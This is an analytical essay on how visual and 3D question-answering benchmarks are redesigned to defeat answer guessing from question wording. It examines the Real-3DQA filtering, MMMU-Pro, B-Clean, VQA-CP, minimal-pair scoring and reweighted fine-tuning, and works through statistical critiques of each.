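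All-or-nothing scores magnify label errors, because one wrong reference answer can make a model fail a whole set. If 5% of the reference answers were wrong, independently, a perfect model would pass only 86% of sets of three and 81% of sets of four. Errors on this scale can't explain a score of 0.5% on the rotation sets or 33% on Beacon3D.

ScanReQA is more vulnerable to imperfect labels because its scoring requires a close match to one reference answer. If a chair and a lamp are both to the left of a desk, a model that answers "chair" fails when the reference answer is "lamp". A perfect model that matched the reference answer 80% of the time would complete 41% of the sets. At 62%, the rate at which people matched ScanQA's reference answers, it would complete only 15%, barely more than GPT4Scene's 12.2%. ScanReQA's annotators removed some bad cases, so its labels are probably more reliable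 than ScanQA's. Having people answer full sets would show how much models could still improve with these labels.

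## Removing the questions that blind models get right

Using sets of related questions reduces the effect of lucky guesses. Another remedy is to delete the questions that a blind model can answer. Ma and colleagues did this to SQA3D in 2026, and the scores of the five models they tested fell by between 27 and 42 points. Many of the deleted questions were probably guessable. But the filter also selects questions by whether the tested models got them right, which alone lowers scores, even for a model that used the scene for every answer.

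### How the filter works

The filtered benchmark, Real-3DQA, supplied the questions for the rotation test. Ma and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. Take three 3D-LLMs (LEO, Chat-Scene and the model named 3D-LLM) and fine-tune a blind version of each.
2. For each pair, mark every SQA3D test question that both the full model and its blind version answer correctly.
3. Remove every question marked for at least one pair.
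4. Remove any question that GPT-4o-mini answers correctly from the text alone.

The paper's count of questions lists the GPT-4o-mini step first, but the order of the steps doesn't affect the final set. Each row below counts only questions that the steps above it had not removed.

| Who answered correctly | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| (Original test set) | | 3,519 |
| GPT-4o-mini, from text | 112 | 3,407 |
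| LEO and its blind version | 1,197 | 2,176 |
| Chat-Scene and its blind version | 459 | 1,717 |
| 3D-LLM and its blind version | 232 | 1,485 |

The LEO row contains a small error, since 3,407 minus 1,197 is 2,210. Either way, the filter removed about 58% of the test.

The paper prints three of the removed questions. One asks what instrument in front of the observer is "ebony and ivory" (a piano), another asks what gives natural light (a window), and the third asks what the observer can write on with a washable marker (a whiteboard). These can clearly be answered from language priors, but three examples can't show that the other 2,000 or so removed questions are like them.

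The filter also keeps some guessable questions, because a question stays if the blind version gets it right and the full model gets it wrong. Blind LEO still scores 13.6% on Real-3DQA under refined exact match, and blind Chat-Scene scores 14.4%. Ma and colleagues conclude from these low scores that the remaining questions depend heavily on 3D input. But the scores had to be low, because the filter had removed most of the questions these two blind models answered correctly. A new blind model built on a different language model would be a fairer test.

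The filter also doesn't target appearance cues, which a blind test can't detect. GPT4Scene correctly answers 52.2% of the remaining colour questions, which may need little geometry, but only 31.1% of the remaining questions about spatial relations.

### How much of the drop the selection produces

The next table gives exact-match scores before and after filtering, in per cent. The last column is calculated from the scores and the sizes of the two test sets.

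| Model | Used in the filter | SQA3D | Real-3DQA | Removed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-LLM | Yes | 47.8 | 7.5 | 77 |
| Chat-3D v2 | No | 45.0 | 3.4 | 75 |
| LEO | Yes | 49.4 | 14.3 | 75 |
| Chat-Scene | Yes | 54.4 | 17.0 | 82 |
| GPT4Scene | No | 60.6 | 33.1 | 81 |

On their project website, Ma and colleagues report a drop of up to 92% and conclude that the high SQA3D scores came largely from linguistic shortcuts. The 92% is Chat-3D v2's relative drop under exact match. Under the refined rule, its score falls from 48.1% to 9.7%, a relative drop of 80%, so some of the 92% drop comes from the wording of its answers.

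A simple example shows why the size of the drop says little about shortcuts. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, and its blind version is also right on 400 of those 500. Removing the 400 leaves 600 questions, of which the model gets 100 right. Its score has fallen from 50% to 17% with no change in its ability. If a is the original accuracy and s is the share of questions that both versions get right, the new score is

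(a − s) / (1 − s).

The result is the same whether the full model guessed the 400 shared answers or found them in the scan.

The full model's score falls even if its correct answers are unrelated to the blind version's. If each version is right on half of the 1,000 questions, both will be right on about 250 by coincidence. Removing those leaves the full model with 250 of 750, or 33%. Removing every question the blind version got right, whatever the full model answered, would leave the full model with 250 of 500, the same 50% as before. The drop to 33% therefore comes entirely from removing only questions that the full model got right.

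The same calculation applies to the real models. LEO and its blind version scored 52.2% and 50.6% on SQA3D under refined exact match. If their successes were unrelated, removing the questions both got right would lower LEO's score to 35%. Its actual score on Real-3DQA is 19.1%. For Chat-Scene, the calculation gives 39%, and the actual score is 22.1%. Removing these questions would therefore produce about half of each drop even if all questions were equally hard.

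### Models that took no part in the filter

GPT4Scene and Chat-3D v2 offer a cleaner test because the filter did not use their answers. Their scores fell by 27.5 and 41.6 points after filtering, but would have stayed about the same if the removed questions were no easier than the rest. Both models got at least 75% of the removed questions right, much like the three models in the filter. The removed questions are therefore easier for models in general, which supports the filter.

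Neither model is fully independent of the models in the filter, though. Chat-3D v2 is an earlier version of Chat-Scene, since *Chat-Scene* (2023) first appeared under the name Chat-3D v2. GPT4Scene has a different design, but it also learned from 3D training data, so it may have learned some of the same typical answers as the models in the filter. According to *GPT4Scene*, this training raised the exact-match score of the underlying model, Qwen2-VL-7B, from 40.7% to 59.4% on SQA3D.

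GPT4Scene's score fell least because it had more correct answers to begin with. It lost about 1,640 of them to the filter, more than LEO's 1,530, and kept about 490.

The drop still doesn't show that GPT4Scene answered the removed questions without using the scene. Removing questions that a model tends to get right lowers its score whether or not it used the scene to answer them. Training a blind GPT4Scene and scoring it on the removed questions would show how many of them it can answer without the scene.

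Ma and colleagues also argue that Real-3DQA shows differences between models more clearly. LEO's lead over Chat-3D v2 grew from 4.4 points to 10.9, and GPT4Scene's lead over Chat-Scene grew from 6.2 points to 16.1. But the number of questions behind each lead hardly changed, going from about 155 to 162 for LEO and from about 218 to 239 for GPT4Scene. The leads in points grew mostly because Real-3DQA has fewer questions in total. The order of the five models didn't change either. Real-3DQA is still the more efficient test, because it separates the models by about as many questions while using less than half as many.

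The filter discarded some informative questions. Chat-Scene got about 204 more questions right than its blind version on SQA3D, but only about 114 more on Real-3DQA. Removing questions that both versions got right can't change this lead, so the drop must come mainly from questions that Chat-Scene got right and its blind version missed. The filter removed them because another model and its blind version, or GPT-4o-mini, had answered them correctly. This assumes that the team used the same scoring rule for filtering and testing. LEO's lead over its blind version grew from about 56 questions to 82.

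### Faulty questions survive the filter

Some SQA3D questions have a wrong or incomplete reference answer. As with the pruning of VSI-Bench, these questions tend to remain after filtering and make up a larger share of the filtered set.

Huang and colleagues provide the best estimate of how common such questions are. They took 100 question-and-answer pairs from ScanQA and SQA3D and had people answer the questions again and rate the quality of the questions and answers from 1 to 5.

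| Benchmark | Human answers matching the reference (%) | Question quality | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScanQA | 62 | 3.44 | 3.60 |
| SQA3D | 80 | 4.64 | 4.46 |

A mismatch can come from human error rather than a faulty question. SQA3D's high quality ratings suggest that human error explains some of its 20% mismatch rate, and the amateur testers in the original SQA3D paper scored about 90%. The sample is also small, so the true match rate could easily be 8 points higher or lower.

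Suppose 20% of SQA3D's questions (about 704) are faulty in this way. If the filter removed none of them, they would make up 47% of Real-3DQA, and a model that understood every room perfectly would score only 53%. If the filter removed them at half the rate of sound questions, they would make up about 32%. If only 10% of SQA3D's questions were faulty, these shares would be 24% and 17%. GPT4Scene's score of 33.1% would be fairly good if the highest possible score were 53%, but poor if it were 90%.

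Ma and colleagues also applied their filter to ScanQA, where the problem is probably worse because people matched the reference answers less often. Having people answer a sample of the questions left in each filtered set would show how high a score is possible.

### MMMU-Pro and the ageing of a filter

To make *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) filtered MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, using a stricter rule that didn't involve the models they planned to compare. They gave each question, without its images, to four text-only models, ten times per model. A model counted as able to answer a question if it was right more than five times, and the team dropped the question if at least three of the four models could answer it.

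This rule limits the effect of luck. A model that picked one of four options at random each time would be right in more than five of ten tries on only 2% of questions, and three such models would almost never all do so on the same question. In practice, a model often repeats the same guess. If each model picked one option at random and always repeated it, about 5% of the questions would still be removed by luck.

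The team drew 1,800 of the questions that passed, 60 from each of 30 subjects. Experts then increased the number of options from four to ten, using GPT-4o to write new options and Claude 3.5 to screen them. They also removed 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images, leaving 1,730. In a second format, the model receives the whole question as a photo or screenshot.

The team tested models at each stage, so it is possible to estimate how much each change contributed. The scores are percentages from 2024.

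| Model | MMMU | Filtered, 4 options | Filtered, 10 options | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 54.1 | 46.6 | 34.1 | 27.0 |

Filtering lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.4 points, while adding answer options lowered it by 10.7. The comparison is approximate because the MMMU column uses that benchmark's validation set, not the full pool before filtering. The drop from filtering is far smaller than on Real-3DQA, probably because the filtering rule was stricter and didn't depend on GPT-4o's own answers.

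Yue and colleagues attribute the overall fall in scores to fewer shortcuts and less guessing. If GPT-4o knew the answers to the same share of questions in both formats and guessed on the rest, going from four options to ten would lower its score by about 6 points, because fewer guesses would be right. The new options also seem to have been harder to rule out, which would explain the other 5 points.

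Models have since nearly solved the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89%. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), which uses the four-option format, ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first on September 1 with 90.64%, slightly above the 88.6% that the best human experts scored on the original MMMU. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have levelled off near the top.

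The filter is also less effective against newer models. Every question in MMMU-Pro had passed the filter with the four text-only models from 2024, but GPT-5.1 later answered 48% of them correctly without the images, where chance is 25%. Newer models have broader knowledge, and some may have been trained on the questions. The prompt may also matter. Yue and colleagues required their text-only models to answer even when they responded that they needed the image, and GPT-5.1 scored lower in the *Mirage* study when told that the image was missing. The original filter may therefore have let some guessable questions through.

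### Filtering with the models under test

Asadi and colleagues therefore propose repeating the filter for each comparison, using the models being compared. Their method, B-Clean, gives each model the questions once without the images. It then removes every question that at least one model answered correctly and scores all the models, with images, on the rest. An optional step trains a text-only model on the removed questions and any available training set, then removes any remaining questions that model can answer. Asadi and colleagues skipped this step when they applied B-Clean to GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. The table gives percentage accuracy with images before and after cleaning.

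| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

B-Clean selects questions using only answers given without images, so it avoids the main flaw in Real-3DQA's filter. But it removes a question if any one model answers correctly, so it also removes many that were answered by luck. Three models guessing independently at random would eliminate 58% of a four-option benchmark and 49% of a five-option one, even if the text contained no clues. B-Clean removed 74% to 77%. Luck alone doesn't explain that much removal, but a large share of the removed questions may have required the image.

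Removing the questions that blind models get right can bias the scores, because models don't guess at random. Removing questions at random would mainly make the scores noisier. Suppose a model that can't interpret a microscope image tends to choose the longest option, with or without the image. B-Clean would remove the questions where the longest option is correct, so the model's usual guess would be wrong on every remaining question. This may be why GPT-5.1 scores 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The score therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 can interpret 15% of microscope images. Selecting hard questions for Video-Index pushed blind scores below chance in a similar way.

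Repeating the blind test several times with the options in a new order, and removing only questions that a model keeps getting right, would remove fewer questions because of lucky guesses. It wouldn't help with a preference for long options, because reordering doesn't change their length. Iterative Bias Pruning also avoids relying on single answers, but does so by using the probability that a text-only model gives to the correct option.

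Gemini-2.5-Pro's steady score on MMMU-Pro is odd, because it had answered 858 of the 1,302 removed questions without images, and those should have been easier for it than the rest. The 68.0% figure may come from a harder version of the test. Vals AI lists 81.3% for a preview version of Gemini-2.5-Pro in the four-option format, 83.2% for GPT-5.1 and 87.5% for Gemini-3-Pro. Relative to those scores, cleaning lowers all three models' results by 13 to 16 points.

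Asadi and colleagues report that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, where GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places. They consider this consistent with guessing having inflated the original ranks. After cleaning, the two models differ by about 5 questions on MMMU-Pro and about 10 on MedXpertQA-MM, too few to rank them reliably. Gemini-3-Pro leads on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning.

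### Which filtered scores can be compared

With B-Clean, a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. If GPT-5.1 had been the only model compared, 901 MMMU-Pro questions would have remained instead of 428. Adding a fourth model would shrink the set again and change every score. Asadi and colleagues warn against comparing these scores with those of models left out of the cleaning. A new model tested on the same 428 questions would have an advantage, because the cleaning didn't remove the questions it could guess.

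Real-3DQA has a milder form of this problem. Its question set is fixed, so researchers can use it to compare new models with each other. But a new model's lead over LEO, Chat-Scene or 3D-LLM may be inflated, because the filter removed questions those three had answered correctly. GPT4Scene's lead over Chat-Scene, counted in questions, barely grew after filtering, so that comparison shows no sign of a large effect.

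MMMU-Pro's scores are the easiest to compare, because the four text-only models used to choose its questions aren't among the models being compared. However, newer models can guess many of the remaining questions. But the kind of guessing found in *Mirage* can't account for the best recent scores. Claude Fable 5.1 missed only about 162 questions. Even if all of these were among the 428 that no model in the B-Clean comparison had answered without images, it still got about 62% of the 428 right. It must have used the images to answer those questions, unless it can guess questions that the earlier models couldn't or has seen the answers before.

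## Building questions so that the shortcut fails

Filtering works on existing questions. Designers can also build a benchmark from the start so that guessing from the wording fails, for example by giving the same question two different answers. Such designs lower blind scores, but each one blocks only the shortcuts its designers anticipated, and some have introduced a new pattern for models to exploit.

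### One question, two pictures

This remedy is older than the 3D benchmarks. *Yin and Yang* (2015) took yes/no questions about clipart scenes and added a closely related scene with the opposite answer for nearly every question. Workers could make the second scene by moving or removing a piece of clipart.

Photographs were much harder to edit, so Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, had workers search for a second photograph instead. They wanted to fix VQA, where "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions starting with "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question starting with "Do you see a" scored 87%. People had written the questions while looking at the photographs, so they tended to ask about a clock tower only when the photograph showed one.

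For each question, a worker saw the 24 photographs most similar to the original and picked one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph. The resulting benchmark, VQA v2, is almost twice the size of the original. A blind model trained on the old questions scored 48.2% on the old benchmark and 41.4% on the new one.

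The blind score didn't fall further partly because many questions have no second photograph with a different answer. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the original questions. In about 9% of cases, the ten workers' most common answer for the new photograph was the same as the old answer. The method tends to fail on some of the most predictable questions because photographs that would change the answer are rare. For example, few photographs show a banana that isn't yellow.

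Scoring both answers in a pair together also reveals failures that ordinary accuracy hides. One model trained on the old questions scored 50.3% on VQA v2, but it got both answers right in only 13.5% of the pairs and gave the same answer for both photographs in 59.9%. After training on the balanced questions, it got both answers right in 17.7% of the pairs.

### Different answers in training and testing

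In VQA v2, the common answers in the training set are still common in the test set, so learning them still helps. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, removed this advantage without collecting new data. They grouped questions with the same opening and the same answer, such as "What color is the" and "white", then put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. A model that learns to answer "white" after this opening will be wrong on nearly every test question with that opening. They named the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

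The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent after training on the matching training set. MCB, which takes the image as input, won the 2016 VQA competition.

| Method | VQA v1 | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the opening | 35.1 | 32.1 | 8.8 |
| Blind model | 48.2 | 43.0 | 16.0 |
| MCB | 61.0 | 59.7 | 36.3 |

The gap between the models with and without vision grows from 12.7 points to 16.7 and then 20.4, so each redesign made the score depend more on the image. On VQA-CP, MCB scored only 41.0% on yes/no questions, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the answer frequencies it had learned favoured the wrong answer. Its low score there therefore doesn't mean that it is bad at processing images. The same learned frequencies would help it on ordinary photographs.

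A method can exploit the shift between training and test answers if the shift is known. Because each group goes entirely to one side, the answers that are common after an opening in training are rare after it in the test, and vice versa. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) exploited this in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* with a method that uses only the first few words of the question and not the image. It counts how often each answer follows each opening in the training set, inverts those frequencies, and uses the result as the odds for picking an answer at random.

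This method scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on questions with numerical answers, compared with 72.8% and 31.1% for the best published methods in the comparison. On questions held out from the training set, where the frequencies had not changed, the method's scores fell to 55.4% and 11.1%. It got almost none of the remaining questions right, so its overall score was 31.8%.

Teney and colleagues found that most published methods for VQA-CP relied on the known shift, deliberately or not. Many researchers had also tuned their models on the test set, because the benchmark has no official validation set. To show the effect of such tuning, the team trained a network to avoid the right answer when the question came with a random image. This raised the network's score from 38.8% to 55.4% at the setting that worked best on the test set, above every published result they listed. Its accuracy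 on the held-out questions fell from 64.7% to 54.2%, so much of the apparent progress came from swapping one set of answer frequencies for another.

They recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of questions and building future benchmarks with several different shifts. VQA-CP is also limited today because its shift affects only models trained on its training set, while off-the-shelf models learn which answers are likely from other data.

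### Why balanced answers didn't protect SQA3D

SQA3D borrows some practices from VQA v2 but does not pair each question with a second scene. Instead, Ma and colleagues resampled the questions by opening words and answer type until no single answer dominated the questions that shared an opening. Text-only models still score about 50% on the benchmark.

The paper's appendix anticipates the reason, which is that a model can also learn from longer sequences of words. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions starting with "Is", with "yes" and "no" equally common:

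| Question | Yes | No | Correct if a model always picks the likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the door closed? | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| Is anyone sitting on the chair? | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| Is the table rectangular? | 35 | 15 | 35 |
| Is the window behind me open? | 15 | 35 | 35 |
| All questions | 100 | 100 | 160 |

A model that uses only the first word gets 100 of the 200 questions right. A model that uses the whole question gets 160 right, or 80%, without any information about the room. To prevent this, the designer has to balance the answers to each wording, as pairing does. Goyal and colleagues had already explained this with a real example from VQA, where "yes" was the answer to 98% of questions starting with "Is there a clock".

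SQA3D was also only lightly balanced. Cleaning and balancing together reduced it from about 35,000 questions to 33,400, so balancing can't have removed many predictable ones. SQA3D suggests that collecting more questions with rare answers would work better, but leaves this for later work.

### Minimal pairs and how to score them

A minimal pair consists of two nearly identical scenes or videos that have opposite answers to the same question. The design resembles VQA v2, but newer benchmarks give credit only if both answers are right. *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to 55,000 questions about videos from nine sources. According to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*, the team paired the videos automatically, which makes such a large set feasible.

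Suppose each question has two possible answers and is asked about two videos, with a different correct answer for each. A model that answers from the question alone gives the same answer for both videos, so it gets exactly one right. It scores 50% on single questions and 0% on pairs. A model that guesses at random for each video also scores 50% on single questions, but it gets both right in ½ × ½, or 25%, of pairs, which is better than the first model's 0%.

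This works only if the model answers each video separately. A model that received both together could give them opposite answers at random and get half the pairs right. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) avoided this on the clipart pairs by having the model answer for each scene independently.

The best open model in the 2025 study scored 40.2% on pairs, while people scored 92.9%. Estimating the share k of pairs that the model understood requires knowing how it guessed on the rest. If it repeated one answer, its score would be k, which would mean it understood about 40% of the pairs. If it tossed a coin for each question, its score would be k + (1 − k)/4, which would mean it understood only about 20%.

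Models can also fail minimal pairs that involve no question. *The Flip Test* (2026) gives video generators two nearly identical starting frames that should lead to opposite outcomes, for example in a game of ring toss. Across 11 models, the predicted outcomes were the same for 72% of real pairs and 89% of simulated ones, so the models could have gotten both outcomes right in at most 28% and 11% of pairs, respectively. They may be predicting what usually follows such a scene, or they may miss the small difference between the frames.

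Pairs block any cue that both members share, such as the wording of the question or the type of room, but not a cue that changes with the answer. If a lamp stands left of a desk in one picture and right of it in the other, a model can answer from their positions in the flat image without judging depth. 3DCueBench addresses this by making such cues point to the wrong answer half the time.

Pairs are also harder to make from scanned rooms than from videos, because few people scan a room twice with one object moved. ScanReQA avoids the problem by reversing the relation in the question and leaving the room unchanged. *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Use 3D Evidence?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) edits the scan instead, for example by removing the keyboards from a room or moving a lamp below a table, so that the same question has a new answer. Edits allow precise control but may leave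 traces that a model could learn to recognise, such as a hole where an object stood.

### Questions where the usual answer fails

Another approach is to write questions that common sense can't answer. Bharadwaj, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Flame3D*, give two ScanQA questions as examples of what to avoid: what material the refrigerator is made of (stainless steel) and what is in the corner of the bath (a shower). For their own benchmark, Compose3D, they hand-wrote questions that take several steps to answer and tagged the objects in the room that each answer refers to.

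Some benchmarks with handwritten questions score the text of an answer separately from the objects it names. For a question like "Where can I sit?", a model can guess "on a chair" but must also identify the chair in this particular room. It can still identify the chair by its category alone, so appearance may be enough. Writing questions by hand is also slow, and it protects only against guesses that the writers can foresee.

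A designer could go further and ask mainly about exceptions, such as refrigerators that aren't steel. But if the benchmark contained only exceptions, "white" might become the best guess, much as inverting the training answer frequencies worked on VQA-CP. Including equal numbers of ordinary and unusual cases would avoid this, though the scores would still be a poorer guide to performance in ordinary kitchens.

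In UNICORNS, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, any ordinary answer to half of the test questions is wrong, because the questions are ambiguous, ask about something the scan doesn't show, or assume something false. For example, one question about a room without a unicorn is "What color is the unicorn on the table?" GPT4Scene and Chat-Scene both correctly said there was no unicorn when asked directly, but answered "white" when asked for its colour.

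The other half of the test consists of answerable questions, so a model can't do well by challenging every premise. GPT4Scene scored highest of the six released 3D-LLMs, with 61.2% on the answerable questions and 40.9% on the others.

UNICORNS also has patterns that a model can learn, though. SceneCOT, fine-tuned on 1,650 of the benchmark's training examples, scored 68.6% on the challenge questions with the scene and 32.7% without it. The wording of some questions probably reveals which response they need. For example, if a question asks what is inside a closed cabinet, the right response is that the scan doesn't show it, whatever the room looks like. The team removed the scene only at test time, so a model also fine-tuned without the scene might score higher than 32.7%.

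*MindEdit-Bench* (2026) offers 8 to 24 options per question, which lowers the score from random guessing to between 4% and 13%. In some questions, each option combines a direction of movement with a direction of rotation, so a model has to get both right. The photographs come from 120 privately captured indoor scenes, which makes it less likely that models saw them in training.

Adding more answer options reduces lucky guesses but doesn't remove language priors. If the wording points to one option, the number of other options matters little. In ScanQA-Choice, extra wrong options even seemed to help the model find the right one.

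### Asking for the whole layout

A short answer gives a model few ways to be wrong. *IDEAL-Bench* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead requires a model to estimate, from a single image, the size of the room and the position, size and orientation of every visible object. The benchmark has 1,000 computer-generated rooms of ten types, so the correct values are known exactly.

Random guesses are rarely correct here, because a position must be within 30 cm of the true one to count. In a room of 4 by 5 metres, a circle of that radius covers about 1.4% of the floor, so a random position would be right about once in 70 tries. Guesses based on typical arrangements can be better, since beds, for example, usually stand against walls. A layout based only on the room type and a list of objects would therefore be a fairer baseline than random positions.

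Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score of the 15 models tested, 62.1 out of 100. That score averages 11 measures, several of which have little to do with geometry. The model scored 100 for producing output in a readable format, 87.5 for naming the type of room and about 90 on each of two measures of object recognition, with the possible object categories listed in the prompt. On geometry alone it scored 40.1, and only 10.8% of its positions were correct.

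The overall average can also favour the wrong model. GPT-4o ranked second by that average, but fifth of six when another model judged pictures rebuilt from the predicted layouts against the originals. GPT-5.4 rose from fifth to second. In a separate check, the judging model's scores agreed fairly well with people's (rank correlation 0.79).

Some of the difficulty comes from the set-up. The protocol allowed the models one attempt per image and suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped with the measurements. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.4, are no longer the strongest available, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

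Exact scoring also has drawbacks. Cai and colleagues used artificial scenes because real scans contain measurement errors and often can't be rendered again with the objects moved. To keep the task manageable, they used only single rectangular rooms where most objects face one of four directions. They placed a few objects at other angles to detect models that rely on this pattern.

Another regularity is that the furniture in the classrooms, offices and libraries stands in neat rows. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.3 for reproducing the regular spacing but only 29.1 for putting the rows in the right place. Its geometry score of 40.1 includes the spacing score, and the other four measures average about 26.

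## Retraining models to rely on the scene

Changing how a model is trained is another way to look for shortcuts. If training that discourages guessing changes which questions a model gets right, the ordinary model was probably guessing some of its answers. Several teams have tried this with 3D and video models, and scores usually rose on questions that are hard to guess. But two training runs always disagree on some questions, even with identical methods, so these experiments also need a second ordinary run for comparison. The main experiment on SQA3D doesn't include that second run.

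### Giving more weight to answers a blind model misses

Along with Real-3DQA, Ma and colleagues proposed 3D-reweighted fine-tuning. They first train a blind model on the questions and answers. They then train the full model with the scene, but multiply the loss on each token of the right answer by a weight:

w = log p(blind) / log p(current model).

Here p(blind) is the probability that the finished blind model assigns to the token, and p(current model) is the probability that the model still in training assigns to it. In the printed formula, both models take only the text as input.

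Suppose the current model gives the right token a probability of 0.5. The token's weight is about 0.15 if the blind model gives it 0.9, and about 3.3, roughly 22 times as much, if the blind model gives it 0.1. The weight also grows as the current model improves. In the second case, raising the current model's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the weight from 3.3 to about 22. Training therefore concentrates on tokens that the current model predicts better than the blind model, which aren't necessarily the hardest ones.

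In their appendix, Ma and colleagues split this loss into two parts. One depends only on the blind model, so training can't change it. The other falls as the scene makes the right answer more likely than the text alone does. They conclude that the method pushes a model to use the scene.

However, a model can also widen that gap by getting worse at guessing. If it gives the right token a probability of 0.5 with the scene, lowering its text-only probability from 0.4 to 0.25 cuts the loss by a third, although the answer is no more likely than before. (This holds if training takes into account how the weight itself changes, as the derivation assumes.)

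### Which scores rose and which fell

Ma and colleagues applied the method to LEO and Chat-Scene. They also made a second test, Real-ScanQA, by filtering ScanQA the same way as SQA3D. The table gives refined exact match as a percentage.

| Model and test | Ordinary training | Blind fine-tuning | Reweighted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEO, Real-3DQA | 19.1 | 13.6 | 29.3 |
| Chat-Scene, Real-3DQA | 22.1 | 14.4 | 33.9 |
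| LEO, Real-ScanQA | 6.1 | 5.9 | 13.9 |
| LEO, SQA3D | 52.2 | 50.6 | 48.2 |
| Chat-Scene, SQA3D | 57.2 | 51.4 | 48.9 |
| LEO, ScanQA | 32.3 | 33.0 | 31.3 |

Scores rose on the filtered tests and fell on the original ones, where the reweighted models did worse than their blind versions. Based on the sizes of the two test sets, reweighting led LEO to answer about 150 more questions correctly on Real-3DQA and about 290 fewer among the questions the filter removed.

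Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to shortcuts and infer that guessing had inflated the earlier scores. Chat-Scene got 591 SQA3D questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and its blind version had also answered 413 of these (70%) correctly.

But 70% is about what one would expect if the losses fell at random, regardless of guessing. The published scores imply that the blind version also correctly answered between 62% and 79% of all the questions that the ordinary Chat-Scene got right.

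Chat-Scene also lost a larger share of its correct answers on the questions that are supposed to need the scene. It lost 150 of roughly 330 on Real-3DQA (46%), compared with 441 of about 1,690 on the removed questions (26%). It more than made up for the Real-3DQA losses with about 325 new correct answers there. These figures are approximate because the count of lost answers doesn't quite match the published scores, perhaps due to a different scoring rule.

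Even if reweighting does suppress guessing, it also lowers accuracy on SQA3D, where the ordinary Chat-Scene answers 57% of the questions correctly and the reweighted one 49%. The ordinary model would therefore still be more useful in rooms like those in SQA3D. On their project website, Ma and colleagues note that language provides useful knowledge of the world as well as shortcuts, and that using the knowledge without the shortcuts remains an open problem.

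### LEO and Chat-Scene helped choose the questions

The gains on Real-3DQA may also come from how the benchmark was filtered. The filter used LEO's and Chat-Scene's own answers, which lowered the scores of those particular training runs. A retrained version makes different mistakes, so the filter lowers its score less.

Blind LEO answers about 200 of the Real-3DQA questions correctly. The ordinary LEO must have got all of these wrong, because the filter removed any question that both versions got right. A second LEO, trained in the ordinary way from a different random start, would probably get some of them right. If it got half of them right and did no worse on the rest, it would score about 26%, close to the 29.3% of the reweighted version. But it would also get some questions wrong that the first run got right, so the gain could be smaller.

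This objection is an inference from how the filter works. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a second ordinary training run, which would show how much of the gain comes from reweighting.

Other scores suggest that the effect isn't the whole explanation. Chat-3D v2 wasn't used in the filter and scores 48.1% on SQA3D, almost the same as the reweighted LEO, but it scores only 9.7% on Real-3DQA. This comparison is imperfect because Chat-3D v2 is closely related to Chat-Scene. The reweighted Chat-Scene also comes within 3 points of GPT4Scene on Real-3DQA, despite trailing it by 14 points on SQA3D.

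Reweighting may also have taught the models to prefer less common answers, whatever the scene contains. Suppose that "brown" is the right answer to 60 of 100 questions with the same wording and "white" to 30. If the blind model has learned these frequencies and the current model still gives both answers the same probability, the 30 white examples count as much as 71 brown ones. Since there are only 60 brown examples, training at that point favours "white". The weights change as the model learns, so the preference may not last. If it does, it would raise scores on a test of questions that blind models tend to get wrong, much as inverted answer frequencies did on VQA-CP.

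### More attention to the scene

Ma and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token contributes when the model processes another. On three random samples of 100 Real-3DQA questions, the reweighted models gave more attention to the 3D tokens when answering. The team takes this as confirmation that the models rely more on the scene.

Attention to scene tokens is weak evidence that a model relies on the scene, because attention doesn't show what information a token carries or whether that information changes the answer. LL3DA, for example, needed its scene tokens even when they contained nothing about the room, so it could have attended heavily to them without learning anything about the layout.

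Changing the tokens and checking the answers is a better test. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GeoReader*, ran this test on a vision-language model that receives extra tokens describing the camera's position in each picture. To make these tokens usable, they first trained a small network to produce tokens that an unmodified vision-language model could use to describe the camera's movement in words. They then trained the vision-language model to answer spatial questions with the tokens. For comparison, they tested 3DThinker, which was trained to make some of its internal features match those of a 3D reconstruction network.

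| Geometric information | GeoReader (%) | 3DThinker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89.2 | 62.7 |
| Set to zero | 77.2 | 62.9 |
| Shuffled | 63.1 | 61.5 |

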